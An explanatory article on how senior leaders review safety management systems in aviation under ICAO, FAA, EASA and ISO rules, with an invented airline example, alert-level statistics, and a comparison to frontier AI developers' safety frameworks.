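# Management review by senior leadership in aviation safety and at frontier AI developers

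## What is a management review?

A management review is a periodic examination of a management system by top management, meaning the people who direct an organisation day to day and control its money and staff. The review must end in recorded decisions. The practice developed in military and industrial quality control and later spread to environmental protection, workplace safety and aviation. Airlines in the United States and many other countries must now run a formal safety system, and regulators expect senior leaders to regularly review how well it works. Researchers have recently begun to hold the companies that build the most capable AI models to similar standards.

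Suppose an airline's chief executive meets every quarter with the heads of flight operations, maintenance, training and finance, with the safety manager there to advise. They review the number of unstable approaches per 1,000 flights, in which the aircraft was too fast, too high or out of line late in the descent. At one mountain airport, the figure has risen from 9 to 16 in a year. Auditors have already found that crews follow the published procedure, so the procedure may be the problem. The chief executive tells flight operations to redesign it, moves money into extra simulator sessions, gives the head of training eight weeks to run them, and asks to see the figure again next quarter. The minutes record each order, with a name and a date.

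The attendees and agenda follow the *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. ICAO recommends that the chief executive lead regular safety meetings in person to monitor performance, make timely decisions, allocate resources and hold managers to their deadlines. It also wants staff to see that the chief executive is in charge of safety.

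### The four components of a safety management system

The executives in that room are reviewing a safety management system, or SMS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, describes the four components of an SMS in *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024). In safety policy, leaders set objectives, assign responsibilities and commit to standards. In safety risk management, staff identify hazards, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, decide what level of risk is acceptable and design controls to reach it. The approach procedure at the mountain airport is one such control. Safety assurance uses audits, investigations and employee reports to check whether the controls work in daily operation. Safety promotion covers the training and communication that teach employees the risks, the controls and how to report a problem.

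Risk management and assurance inform each other. When monitoring finds a bad result, the FAA wants the organisation to check first whether people are using the control as designed. If they have missed training or lack the right tools, managers correct that. If they are using the control as designed, the design is at fault and the problem goes back to risk management. The crews at the invented airline were already following the procedure, so the order was to redesign it.

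Most of this work does not involve the chief executive. The managers who run each process are responsible for checking it, and senior leaders carry out a higher-level review. The FAA's *Introduction to Safety Management Systems for Air Operators* (2006) called for top management to regularly review the outputs of risk management, the outputs of assurance and the lessons learned, and then to assess whether the organisation needed to change its operations or the SMS itself.

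Senior leaders are needed for changes to the SMS itself. A training manager can fix a course, but only someone with authority over the whole budget can decide that the airline needs twice as much simulator time, or that its reporting scheme misses a whole class of hazard. Under ICAO's guidance on authority, a manager may likewise accept risks up to a certain level and must refer larger ones to someone more senior. The most senior is the accountable executive, the one identifiable person who answers for the SMS and cannot delegate decisions about its resources. ICAO lists management review with audits, safety culture surveys and tracking of repeat incidents as ways to judge whether an SMS works, and it advises against relying on performance indicators alone.

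### Plan, do, check, act

The management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) follow the same circular logic, usually called the plan-do-check-act cycle. They include ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental protection and, since 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. An organisation plans by setting objectives and designing processes to meet them. It runs those processes, checks the results against the plan, and acts on any differences by making the necessary changes. The next plan starts from there. The components of an SMS fit the cycle fairly well, with risk management as planning and assurance as checking.

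The leaders' review can reasonably be placed under either "check" or "act", because leaders first look at evidence and then decide what to do about it. If they only look at the charts, they have done only the "check" part. In a newsletter article on the 2008 edition of ISO 9001, NQA, a company that certifies management systems, put internal audit under "check" and management review under "act". Since 2015, ISO has placed the review in clause 9.3, within the chapter on performance evaluation, which corresponds to "check".

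### From quality to safety

The duty to hold management reviews is older than ISO 9001. In December 1963 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-Q-9858A, a specification for its contractors' quality programmes. It included the sentence "Management regularly shall review the status and adequacy of the quality program", which the department was still reproducing in its *Military Handbook-Evaluation of Contractor's Quality Program* (1990). Internal auditing has roots in the same period. A contractor recalls in Quality Digest that one of the first comprehensive internal audit programmes dates to 1961, when the Fleet Ballistic Missile programme began to demand stringent audits from its suppliers.

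Beckerdite (1992), a US Navy officer, later compared the military specification with the first edition of ISO 9001, clause by clause, in *The Use of International Standards Organization ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standards* to see whether the Pentagon could switch to the ISO standard. The two were similar on management review. Under ISO 9001, the purpose of the review was to ensure that the quality system remained suitable and effective, and suppliers had to keep records of it. The 1994 edition also named "management with executive responsibility" as the reviewers, at "defined" intervals, which made it harder to leave the job to the quality department. In *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995), the Department of Defense announced that it would cancel the old specification in October 1996, and it accepted ISO standards without asking contractors for certification.

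Aviation adopted these ideas in stages. According to Bentley (2021), a trainer in aviation compliance, European authorities first specifically required an independent audit function within flight operations in 1998, under the JAR-OPS 1 code. Sofema Aviation Services (2019) reports that rules modelled on that code gave the airline's accountable manager overall responsibility for the quality system, including the frequency and format of "internal management evaluation". This evaluation was already in substance a review by leaders, though it still focused on quality.

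The shift to safety came in March 2006, when ICAO adopted a standard calling on member states to require an SMS of every air carrier, according to the FAA's 2015 airline rule. In June 2006, the FAA issued its own guidance, which was voluntary at the time. The agency called an SMS "essentially a quality management approach to controlling risk" and wrote that it had derived the assurance functions "almost directly" from ISO 9000 and its own earlier guidance on internal evaluation. It also took its definition of top management from ISO. An appendix matched each clause to its counterparts in other standards, so that a company already holding management reviews under ISO 9001 or ISO 14001 could see which meeting to build on.

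The voluntary scheme became mandatory for airlines in 2015. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and certain aircraft manufacturers. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

When management review moved from quality to safety, what it measures performance against changed. According to ICAO, a quality system focuses on consistent products that meet their specifications, while an SMS focuses on hazards and the control of risk. The mountain-airport procedure would do well in a narrow quality review because every crew conformed to it, but it fails a safety review because aircraft keep arriving too fast.

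### Frontier AI developers and their frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at the leading edge of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A frontier safety framework is such a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists what they typically specify: how a catastrophe might happen, how the developer gathers evidence of a model's capabilities, which safety measures are adequate at a given level of capability, and how the developer will keep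 to the framework and keep it effective. A management review fits most naturally under the last of these. The comparison with an SMS appeals to researchers because both are organisation-wide arrangements for controlling rare and very serious harm, and aviation has much longer experience of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) argues for borrowing from other fields because they have tested their risk standards over many years, while AI frameworks still lack solid, harmonised structures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One difference is that American airlines must have an SMS by law, while AI developers began writing their frameworks voluntarily.

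### Four activities that people confuse

"Safety review" can mean several different jobs in either industry, and an organisation may do one of them well while neglecting another.

| Activity | Question | Who answers it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Does the system follow its own rules and work as intended? | People independent of the work they audit | On a planned schedule |
| Management review | Is the system good enough, and what will we change? | Top management | At regular intervals |
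| Board oversight | Is management doing its job? | Directors, who supervise the company without running it | At board and committee meetings |
| Release approval | May this product or change go ahead? | Whoever holds authority over that decision | Before each launch |

Audit and management review call for nearly opposite qualifications. The FAA bars auditors from auditing their own work and wants anyone who evaluates an operating department to be independent of it, whereas a management review belongs to the people who own the system. According to a note in the first edition of ISO 9001, which Beckerdite reproduces, managers with direct responsibility for the system are to carry out the reviews, which normally include the results of internal audits. Executives have the power to change budgets, which auditors lack, but because executives are judging their own work, they need findings from auditors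 who have enough distance to report bad news. The FAA lets top management do both jobs together only in very small companies.

Auditors check more than compliance with rules. ICAO wants them to ask whether staff understand a procedure and whether it achieves its purpose, so a good auditor might well conclude that the mountain approach does not work. The chief executive still has to decide what the airline should give up to fix it. Internal audit has a particular justification in AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the governance researcher Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own commitments, and that an audit function would check whether they comply in substance.

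Board oversight is one level above management review. Directors can question the chief executive, demand better information and ultimately appoint someone else. They depend heavily on what management chooses to show them, and they do not normally redesign procedures. In aviation, a "safety review board" is a committee of the accountable executive and senior managers, not part of the board of directors. The best-known safety bodies at AI developers are at board level or above. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of that company's directors.

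Release approval is tied to an event. Its closest equivalent in aviation is what ICAO calls the management of change. New equipment or a major reorganisation triggers a formal process in which staff describe the change, assess its hazards and draw up a plan. The person with overall responsibility for the change then signs to confirm that it is safe to implement. For release decisions, AI researchers have proposed a more demanding tool, the safety case, which entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A developer would typically prepare one before a major decision. A safety case covers a single AI system, whereas a framework governs the whole organisation.

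Release approval at an AI developer is a decision about one model, while in a management review leaders examine whether the process behind such decisions is still sound. Outsiders probably mistake release approval for a management review more easily than any other activity, since senior people may take part and the decision has real consequences. ICAO cautions that small changes often go unnoticed individually even when their cumulative effect is considerable. A company could approve ten model releases in a row, each on defensible grounds, without its leaders ever examining whether the tests behind all ten can still detect the danger.

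## What do aviation rules require of senior leaders?

Aviation law leaves the accountable executive a good deal of freedom over how, and how often, to review the company's safety system. ICAO adopts global standards, national and European authorities write them into binding law, and all of these bodies publish guidance on how to comply. Much of what people think of as a management review, such as a meeting of executives with minutes taken, comes from the guidance.

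### Annex 19 and the accountable executive

ICAO's standards on safety management are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. They bind governments, which then set binding rules for companies. In *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), ICAO reminds governments that the standards have only "conditional binding force", because a country may notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

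Under Annex 19, an airline must identify its accountable executive, make its senior managers directly accountable for safety, appoint a safety manager, and define which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable. The accountable executive signs the safety policy. The airline must periodically review that policy and its safety objectives, and must monitor and assess the processes of its safety management system to keep the system working or improve it. The framework does not mention a review board or a management review, or specify who should carry out the assessment.

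ICAO gives more detail in its *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859), which is guidance that companies can adapt. The accountable executive is typically the chief executive. Under the manual, this person cannot delegate decisions on resources or the setting of acceptable risk limits, and has final authority to stop an operation. Where one legal entity holds several certificates, ICAO recommends a single accountable executive for all of them if possible.

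### The safety review board and the action groups

The manual recommends two levels of committee. The higher one is the safety review board, made up of the accountable executive and the senior managers. It deals with policy, resource allocation and the performance of the whole organisation. Its members monitor whether the SMS is effective, whether managers put risk controls in place on time, and how results compare with the company's policy and objectives.

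The safety manager attends as an adviser. ICAO says that person should have a direct line to the accountable executive and, where possible, should not be directly involved in delivering the service. It also warns against combining the role with a job that creates a conflict of interest. For instance, a finance manager who is also the safety manager would be competing with the safety department for the same money.

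Safety action groups work below the board. A designated manager chairs each group, which includes managers and front-line staff. The groups monitor safety performance in their own part of the company, assess the effect of operational changes, coordinate work on risk controls and check whether particular controls have worked.

At the invented airline with the mountain airport, the flight operations action group might include a few captains who regularly fly the approach and would probably be the first to see the rise in unstable approaches. The group could change the crew briefing on its own authority. If the remaining risk was higher than its chair could accept, the chair would have to refer it to someone more senior, and it could eventually reach the review board. The board could pay for a new procedure and more simulator time, or suspend flights to the airport. Its decision would go back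 to the action group, which would organise the work and later check whether the rate of unstable approaches had fallen.

In its manual, ICAO describes management review separately from the review board. In a management review, senior managers assess whether the organisation is meeting its safety objectives and use all the available performance information to identify overall trends. ICAO calls this review important and says it "may be carried out" by the highest-level safety committee. A company can therefore combine the two in one meeting, and most would have little reason to hold them separately, since the same people would attend. The risk is that urgent operational items leave too little time to discuss the broader question of whether the system itself is good enough.

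### What Amendment 2 changed

The second amendment to Annex 19, which has applied since 26 November 2026, barely changes the duties of leaders. Companies must now have a way to measure progress towards their safety objectives, which gives a review board something definite to look at, but ICAO did not add a requirement for the board.

ICAO now requires more of governments. Its slides, *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), prepared for a meeting of Middle Eastern aviation authorities in Cairo, mark which recommendations have become standards. ICAO used to recommend that governments periodically review the safety performance of individual companies. Governments must now periodically assess the SMS of each airline, airport or other provider that Annex 19 covers, and monitor its safety performance. They must also establish a surveillance policy that specifies when a company with an SMS may resolve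 a safety problem internally to the authority's satisfaction.

The guidance has been slower to change. In *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, Belshaw (2026) told the international federation of air traffic controllers that ICAO had delayed the fifth edition of the manual to the first half of 2026. In July 2026, ICAO still listed the 2018 edition on its website.

### The duty to review in American law

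The American rules, in Part 5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5), are more explicit about the chief executive's role. Section 5.25 requires the accountable executive to have final authority over the operations, control the money and staff, and retain ultimate responsibility for safety performance, so a safety director with no budget would not qualify.

The same section requires this person to "regularly review" safety performance and to direct corrective action when it is substandard. Three later sections explain where the evidence comes from and what happens to it.

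In section 5.71, the FAA requires companies to collect and analyse data. They must monitor their operations and operating environment, audit their processes, evaluate the SMS, and investigate accidents, incidents and possible breaches of the rules. They must also look into hazards that outsiders report and run a confidential reporting system through which employees can raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

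Section 5.73 requires the company to assess its performance against its safety objectives, and the assessments must "include reviews by the accountable executive". They must establish whether staff comply with the risk controls, whether the controls and the SMS work, and whether there are new hazards. If a control is ineffective or there is a new hazard, the company must return to its risk management process to address the problem. Section 5.75 requires the company to have processes for correcting the deficiencies that the assessments identify.

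The accountable executive must also designate managers to report regularly to him or her on the performance of the SMS and on any need to improve it. As part of their accountability for safety, all other managers must advise the executive on the same points.

The main weakness of these rules is probably that companies choose their own safety objectives. The FAA defines safety performance as what a company has achieved relative to those objectives, so an airline that set itself easy targets could hold a review every month, find nothing substandard and order no changes. Part 5 offers some protection against this. Section 5.73 also requires the assessment to look for new hazards and ineffective controls, which can turn up even when every target has been met, so a chief executive who checked only the targets would not meet the requirement.

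Section 5.97 requires companies to keep the outputs of their safety assurance processes for at least five years, and the outputs of risk management for as long as the related control remains relevant. Since the executive's reviews are part of safety assurance, their results should fall under the five-year rule. The FAA does not specify minutes, a list of attendees or a record of the discussion. A short list of decisions might be enough, although it would show little about how the executive reached them.

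### Whom the 2024 rule added

The 2024 rule, which extended Part 5 beyond the airlines, gave each group of companies its own timetable.

| Company | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Airlines that already had an SMS acceptable to the FAA | Revise it to meet the new requirements by 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter and commuter operators, and commercial air tour operators | Put an SMS in place and send the FAA a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027 |
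| Existing manufacturers that build a product under a production certificate and hold, or are licensed to use, the approval of its design | Submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and have the SMS running by 28 May 2027 |
| Holders of a design approval who already let another company build the product under licence | Meet the same two dates as the manufacturers |

New applicants for permission to run an airline, a charter service or air tours get no such grace period and must develop and implement an SMS as part of starting up. Companies that apply to manufacture a product, or that license out a design later, get 36 months from the date they submit their plan.

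The FAA first proposed giving charter and air tour operators 24 months to comply, then extended this to 36 after public comment. As of December 2026, an existing charter company can still legally operate without an SMS, so its chief executive may not yet have a duty under Part 5 to review one.

The rule applies even to very small operators. If a single pilot does all of an operator's safety-related work, the FAA waives the confidential reporting system and the duty to designate managers, but not the regular review. As the accountable executive, that pilot must still compare performance with objectives and correct what is wrong.

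The need for FAA approval also varies. Manufacturers need the FAA to approve their implementation plans, while existing charter operators only declare that they comply. Airlines that revised an existing SMS did not need the FAA to accept the revisions. All of them must give the agency, on request, information and data showing that their SMS meets the rules. Companies that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must also send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months, so the agency learns about some concerns inside those companies without relying on what executives choose to discuss.

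### The safety review board in Europe

European law calls the accountable executive the accountable manager. This person must have the authority to ensure that the company can finance all its activities and carry them out in line with the rules, and is responsible for an effective management system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also publishes two kinds of text that rank below the law. "Acceptable means of compliance" describe a method that will satisfy the authorities, though a company may propose another that meets the law equally well. "Guidance material" explains and illustrates the rules.

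The safety review board is part of the acceptable means of compliance. The United Kingdom adopted the European system before it left EASA and still publishes its own version. In *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) expects complex air operators to have both a safety manager and a safety review board. Under the equivalent text for manufacturers, *AMC1 21.A.139(a) Production management system*, the accountable manager normally chairs the board. The board should monitor performance against the safety policy and objectives, whether safety actions are timely, and whether the management system's processes are effective. The company may adapt the board's membership to its needs.

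The UKFSC's *Organisational Structures*, an industry paper on the European proposals, adds that the heads of the functional areas sit on the review board and that the board should ensure sufficient resources for the required safety performance. Safety action groups have a lower status. EASA put them in the guidance material when it published its texts for air operators in 2012. A complex airline that wanted no review board would need to satisfy its authority that another arrangement did the same work, but it could probably drop an action group with much less argument.

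EASA has since aligned its requirements for different kinds of company. According to EASA's *Safety Management System and Management System*, maintenance organisations approved under its Part-145 rules have needed an SMS since December 2024, and a company with several approvals can run one management system for all of them. An airline that maintains its own aircraft could therefore use one review board for flight operations and maintenance, which matters because many hazards arise from how the two interact.

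Large airline groups are harder to fit into this scheme. Each airline in a group has its own operating certificate and is legally responsible for its own management system, even if the parent company sets common policies. In *Guidance for the oversight of group operations*, Transport Malta notes that some authorities have struggled to identify clearly who is accountable for what within such groups. The law assigns the review to the accountable manager because that person is supposed to have authority over money and staff. In a group, however, the accountable manager of a subsidiary may chair its review board while people elsewhere in the group make those decisions.

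### "Regularly", without a number

The words "regularly" and "periodically" appear throughout these texts without a maximum interval. This is partly deliberate. The same American rules cover airlines with hundreds of aircraft and air tour businesses with one or two, and the FAA requires an SMS to be appropriate to a company's size, scope and complexity. Quarterly meetings could be too infrequent for a large airline during a merger but more than a business with one pilot needs.

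Because the rules set no fixed interval, nobody can point to a date on which a review became overdue. An executive who last looked at safety performance fourteen months ago can claim to do so regularly, and an inspector who disagrees has to argue from the circumstances. The rules also leave the agenda largely to the company, whereas the ISO standards list the information that a management review must consider.

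The airline industry's own audit programme has been stricter. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which airlines must pass to become members. Editions of the IOSA standards manual from the 2010s required an airline to review its management system at least every 12 months. The airline had to consider whether the system remained suitable, adequate and effective, and whether to change its structure, procedures or allocation of resources. This is very close to ISO's idea of a management review. But IOSA is not law. An airline that fails the audit can lose its IOSA registration, but only its government can take away its operating certificate.

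A company can also set the interval between meetings itself, in its SMS manual. Missing a meeting then breaches the company's own procedures, which an auditor or inspector can establish far more easily than a failure to act "regularly".

### How inspectors judge a review

European inspectors use a scale with four grades. A process is "present" if the company has documented it, "suitable" if it fits the company's size and risks, "operating" if people actually use it, and "effective" if it achieves its purpose. North Macedonia's CAA, in its *Management System audit checklist* (2026), applies the scale to air operators under the European rules. Its treatment of safety objectives shows how the grades bear on senior leaders:

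- Present: the company has set objectives that are consistent with its safety policy.
- Suitable: the objectives are relevant to its activities, and managers at the right level monitor them.
- Operating: the safety review board, or an equivalent body, monitors the objectives and adjusts them when needed.
- Effective: senior managers monitor whether the company achieves its objectives and take action to ensure that it does.

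A board that meets four times a year and notes the figures would probably reach "operating", but it would need to show that it had acted on the figures to reach "effective".

Inspectors look for this evidence in the review board's minutes, which show how its members follow the objectives. They also interview the accountable manager about the safety policy and look for decisions consistent with it. North Macedonia's CAA also tells them to compare planned resources with actual ones, to check whether the board or the accountable manager discusses resources, and to look for evidence of decisions on whether risks were acceptable. The list also includes evidence that the company has stopped activities because the risk was too high. This test is demanding because stopping costs money and is hard to fake afterwards. It is also ambiguous, because a company that has never stopped anything may have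 been reckless or may have had no reason to stop.

Interviews and minutes are limited as evidence because an accountable manager can prepare for an interview and the company writes its own minutes. Inspectors therefore also talk to staff and ask whether they can report problems without fear. Comparing the minutes with what staff say can reveal a discrepancy that neither source would show alone, for example when the minutes record strong concern about crew fatigue but the crews have never heard of any action on it.

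A process can take time to reach the highest grade. In the 2017 issue of its *Management System Assessment Tool*, EASA expected authorities to make sure that processes were present, suitable and operating within the first cycle of oversight, and wrote that a company "may eventually have" effective ones. An EASA form for assessing the periodic review of a safety policy is more lenient at one point, where its guidance describes a review that the procedures specify and the company has scheduled but "not necessarily performed yet". This is reasonable for a new SMS, because there may have been nothing to review. At an established company, the same evidence would show little more than that a review had been scheduled.

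This is why regulators are supposed to return. SM ICG's *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019), a joint product of several aviation authorities, recommends regular re-evaluation through visits, meetings and desktop reviews to check that processes are still operating or effective. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* states that it is not legally binding and that authorities should use it as a flexible aid, not as a checklist. North Macedonia's form does have boxes to tick, but it also includes instructions to interview people and examine evidence. Assessments depend heavily on the inspector, and Transport Malta reports that interpretations of the rules differ "down to inspector's level".

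### What a regulator can do

Annex 19 requires governments to have a documented process for resolving safety problems, with measures "up to and including enforcement", and to track whether companies resolve them on time. A government will usually start with milder measures when a company misses a management review or holds an empty one, because no aircraft is in immediate danger.

In Europe, companies must give inspectors access to their premises, documents and records. When inspectors find a breach, they classify it by seriousness. A missing management review would most likely be a level 2 finding, the less serious kind. The company then has to identify the root cause, propose a corrective action plan and carry it out. The initial deadline is normally three months. If the company does not submit an acceptable plan or fails to carry it out in time, the authority must raise the finding to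 level 1. It must then act immediately to prohibit or limit the company's activities, and it can suspend or revoke the certificate. Having no accountable manager is a level 1 finding from the start.

The FAA cites 49 U.S.C. 44709 as part of its legal authority for Part 5. That section allows the agency to reinspect a certificate holder and to amend, suspend or revoke its certificate where safety requires it. The agency can also seek civil penalties for breaches of its regulations.

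Missing records are much easier to prove than a superficial review. An airline that cannot produce any output from its chief executive's reviews over the past five years has a record-keeping problem, whether or not the reviews took place. The FAA has not defined how thorough a review must be, so an inspector would probably do better to trace a single known deficiency through the airline's files than to argue that a review was too superficial. Suppose the data showed unstable approaches rising for a year, and the chief executive saw the figures each quarter, but nobody ordered a correction. The airline would then have to answer for a possible breach of sections 5.25 and 5.75, even if its minutes were complete.

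## What goes into a review, and what must come out?

Clause 9.3 of ISO's management standards, unlike the aviation rules, lists what top management must consider in a review and what kind of result the review must produce. The clause is much the same across standards because the committees that write the standards start from a common template in Annex SL of ISO's directives, with identical clause numbers, titles and core text (ISO, 2021). Each committee then adds what its own subject needs.

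### The three parts of clause 9.3

Under the general duty in clause 9.3.1, top management must review the system at planned intervals to make sure it remains suitable, adequate and effective. The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 9.3.1* states the same duty for information security. "Planned" is a little stricter than "regularly", the word used in American aviation law, because the company has to set the interval in advance.

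"Suitable", "adequate" and "effective" mean different things. *11 key changes to implement for ISO 9001:2026*, a guide from the consultancy Advisera, describes a packaging company that considered each separately. For suitability, the company asked whether its quality system supported its new eco-friendly products. For adequacy, it asked whether its processes, resources and controls covered the new work. For effectiveness, it asked whether the system was achieving its intended results, such as products that met their specifications. As a result, the company redesigned some processes and updated its supplier controls.

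Clause 9.3.2 lists the information the review must cover, called inputs. Clause 9.3.3 requires the results to include decisions on opportunities for improvement and on any changes the system needs, so a meeting that only receives a report does not meet the clause. The company must also keep documents as evidence of the results.

NIST, the US standards agency, has mapped its AI risk guidance to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The mapping pairs all three parts of clause 9.3 with the principle that executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. It also pairs the results clause with prioritizing known risks by impact, likelihood and available resources.

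### The inputs

The common template has seven main inputs. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Input | What it is for | Example at an airline |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from earlier reviews | To find out whether managers did what the last review ordered | Eleven of twelve bases now use the de-icing checklist ordered in January |
| Changes in circumstances, inside or outside the company | To ask whether a system built for last year's business still fits | A third of captains joined in the past year |
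| Changes in what interested parties need or expect | To pick up new demands from regulators, customers, staff or neighbours | The regulator wants data on runway overruns every quarter |
| Nonconformities and corrective actions | To see where work departed from requirements, and whether the same fault keeps returning | Two bases missed the same engine inspection |
| Results of monitoring and measurement | To follow performance over time | Unstable approaches have risen for three months |
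| Audit results | To set an independent check beside what managers report about their own departments | Crews fly the mountain approach exactly as published |
| Opportunities for improvement | To let leaders act before anything has failed | Another airline offers software that warns pilots when they are too high |

ISO asks for trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results. Leaders can decide little from a single figure, since they cannot tell whether it is normal. They can also use one input to interpret another. In the table, for example, the audit result helps them interpret the rise in unstable approaches.

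### How the standards differ

ISO 9001, the quality standard, also requires leaders to consider customer satisfaction, progress towards quality objectives, supplier performance, whether resources are adequate, and whether earlier actions on risks and opportunities worked. The results must include decisions on resource needs, which the common template does not mention.

ISO 45001 (2018), on occupational safety, involves workers more than the other standards do. The review's inputs include incidents, the company's compliance with legal requirements, and the consultation and participation of workers. The results must cover resources, any actions needed and any implications for the company's strategic direction. Top management must then communicate the relevant results to workers and their representatives. The other standards lack this check, which lets people exposed to a hazard learn what leaders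 decided about it and object if they decided nothing.

ISO/IEC 42001 stays close to the common template. It requires companies to assess their AI systems' risks and effects on people and society, but clause 9.3 does not list those assessments, or AI incidents, as separate inputs. A company would probably include them under monitoring results or changed circumstances. It could also satisfy the clause on paper with a review that showed leaders only summary figures. *Management review results*, a paraphrase of the standard by the compliance vendor Cyberday, lists the template's two kinds of decision, on improvement and on changes to the system, but does not mention resources.

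ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. Companies with certificates under the 2015 edition have until 30 September 2029 to move to it, according to ISO 9001 Checklist's *ISO 9001:2026 revision update*. The main change to clause 9.3 is that reviews must now explicitly consider changes in the needs and expectations of relevant interested parties. The 2015 edition already asked for feedback from them, but feedback concerns what the company has delivered rather than what it will have to deliver next. The change brings ISO 9001 into line with the common template.

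Two requirements added elsewhere in the new edition also affect management reviews. Advisera explains that each internal audit must now have defined objectives, such as testing whether supplier controls work, which should give leaders more useful findings than a routine checklist. A company planning a change to its quality system must also consider how it will judge whether the change has worked, and many of these changes will come out of management reviews.

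### Setting an alert level

ISO leaves companies to decide when a trend deserves action, but aviation has a simple statistical method for deciding. In the 2013 edition of its safety manual, ICAO based the alert levels for each indicator on the indicator's record in the previous year. The airline calculates the mean of last year's monthly rates and their standard deviation, which measures how far the months typically lie from the mean. It then draws lines on this year's chart at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean.

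The formula for the standard deviation is √(Σ(x − μ)² / N), where x is each rate, μ is the mean and N is the number of rates. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* works through an example with four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3.0. Each rate differs from it by 0.5, so the squared differences all equal 0.25, as does their average, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The three lines are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5.

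Under the 2013 rules, an alert occurs if any of these happens in the current year:

- one point lies above the line at three standard deviations;
- two consecutive points lie above the line at two standard deviations;
- three consecutive points lie above the line at one standard deviation.

One very bad month therefore triggers an alert immediately, while a small rise must last three months to do so. ICAO expected the airline to investigate each alert further to find its root cause, and to take any action needed. It also suggested a target, such as a yearly mean 5% below the previous year's. The airline would recalculate the lines and the target for each new period.

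Senior leaders should probably know the method's weaknesses before they read the charts. One is that when counts are small, a single incident can make the difference between a month that needs no follow-up and the most serious kind of alert. In the manual's sample data, the fictional Alpha Airline flew 3,482 hours in March and had two reportable incidents, or 0.57 per 1,000 hours. This was just above the second line of 0.56, but the rate was back to zero in April, so there was no alert. A third incident in March would have taken the rate to 0.86, well above the top line of 0.73.

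False alerts are another problem. If an indicator's monthly rates vary only by chance around an unchanged mean, in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 16% of months will lie above the first line, and any three given months will all do so about 0.4% of the time. Over a full year, the three rules together would produce a false alert on roughly one indicator in twenty, so an airline with twenty indicators should expect about one false alert a year. The number is probably higher, because twelve months of data give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, a chapter on statistical process control, says that the Western Electric rules, a similar and older set from manufacturing, work best with 20 to 30 data points and miss more real changes with fewer.

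Moving alert thresholds only trades missed problems for false alarms, or the reverse. In guidance on aircraft maintenance, Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* warns against setting alert levels so high that a major increase in failures goes unnoticed, or so low that ordinary variation sets off too many alerts.

ICAO took a more cautious approach in the 2018 edition of the manual, which replaced the 2013 one. It kept the mean and standard deviation as one possible method but dropped the rules about consecutive points. It no longer expects a trigger for every indicator. It considers triggers best suited to purely technical systems, such as engine monitoring, because reliable measures are harder to find where people are involved. ICAO also says that crossing a trigger is not necessarily a sign of failure. A trigger is meant to get the attention of decision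 makers, who then decide whether the circumstances call for remedial action.

ICAO has since moved its guidance on analysing safety data into a separate volume, the *Safety Intelligence Manual*. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual*, revised in 2025, still uses the older approach and gives airlines alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the average.

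### From the alert to the briefing paper

The invented airline with the mountain airport can show how an alert leads to a decision. It operates 10,000 flights a month. Last year its unstable approaches averaged 4.0 per 1,000 flights across the whole network, with a monthly standard deviation of 0.5, so this year's lines are at 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The rate is 4.6 in January, 4.7 in February and 4.8 in March. No month reaches the second line, but March triggers an alert under the 2013 rules because it is the third consecutive month above the first.

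The airline tracks this figure because an unstable approach can end in a runway excursion, when an aircraft runs off the runway. ICAO uses the two events to show how indicators fit together. Runway excursions are the outcome to prevent, unstable approaches are the warning sign, and the share of pilots trained in stable approaches measures what the airline is doing to prevent excursions.

As soon as the March figure arrives, the safety manager breaks the three-month total down by airport, without waiting for the quarterly review. The airline had 141 unstable approaches in those three months, compared with the 120 expected from last year's average. All 21 extra approaches were at the mountain airport, which had 48 in 3,000 flights, or 16 per 1,000, up from 9 per 1,000 last year. The rate was unchanged everywhere else.

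This breakdown is much stronger evidence than the alert, because chance could fairly easily produce a few slightly high months across a network but would very rarely push one airport's rate from 9 to 16. An average can also hide a large local change. The rate at the mountain airport nearly doubled while the network's rose by less than a fifth. If the airline had flown there only 200 times a month, the same deterioration would have raised the network rate from 4.0 to about 4.1, which is too little to trigger an alert.

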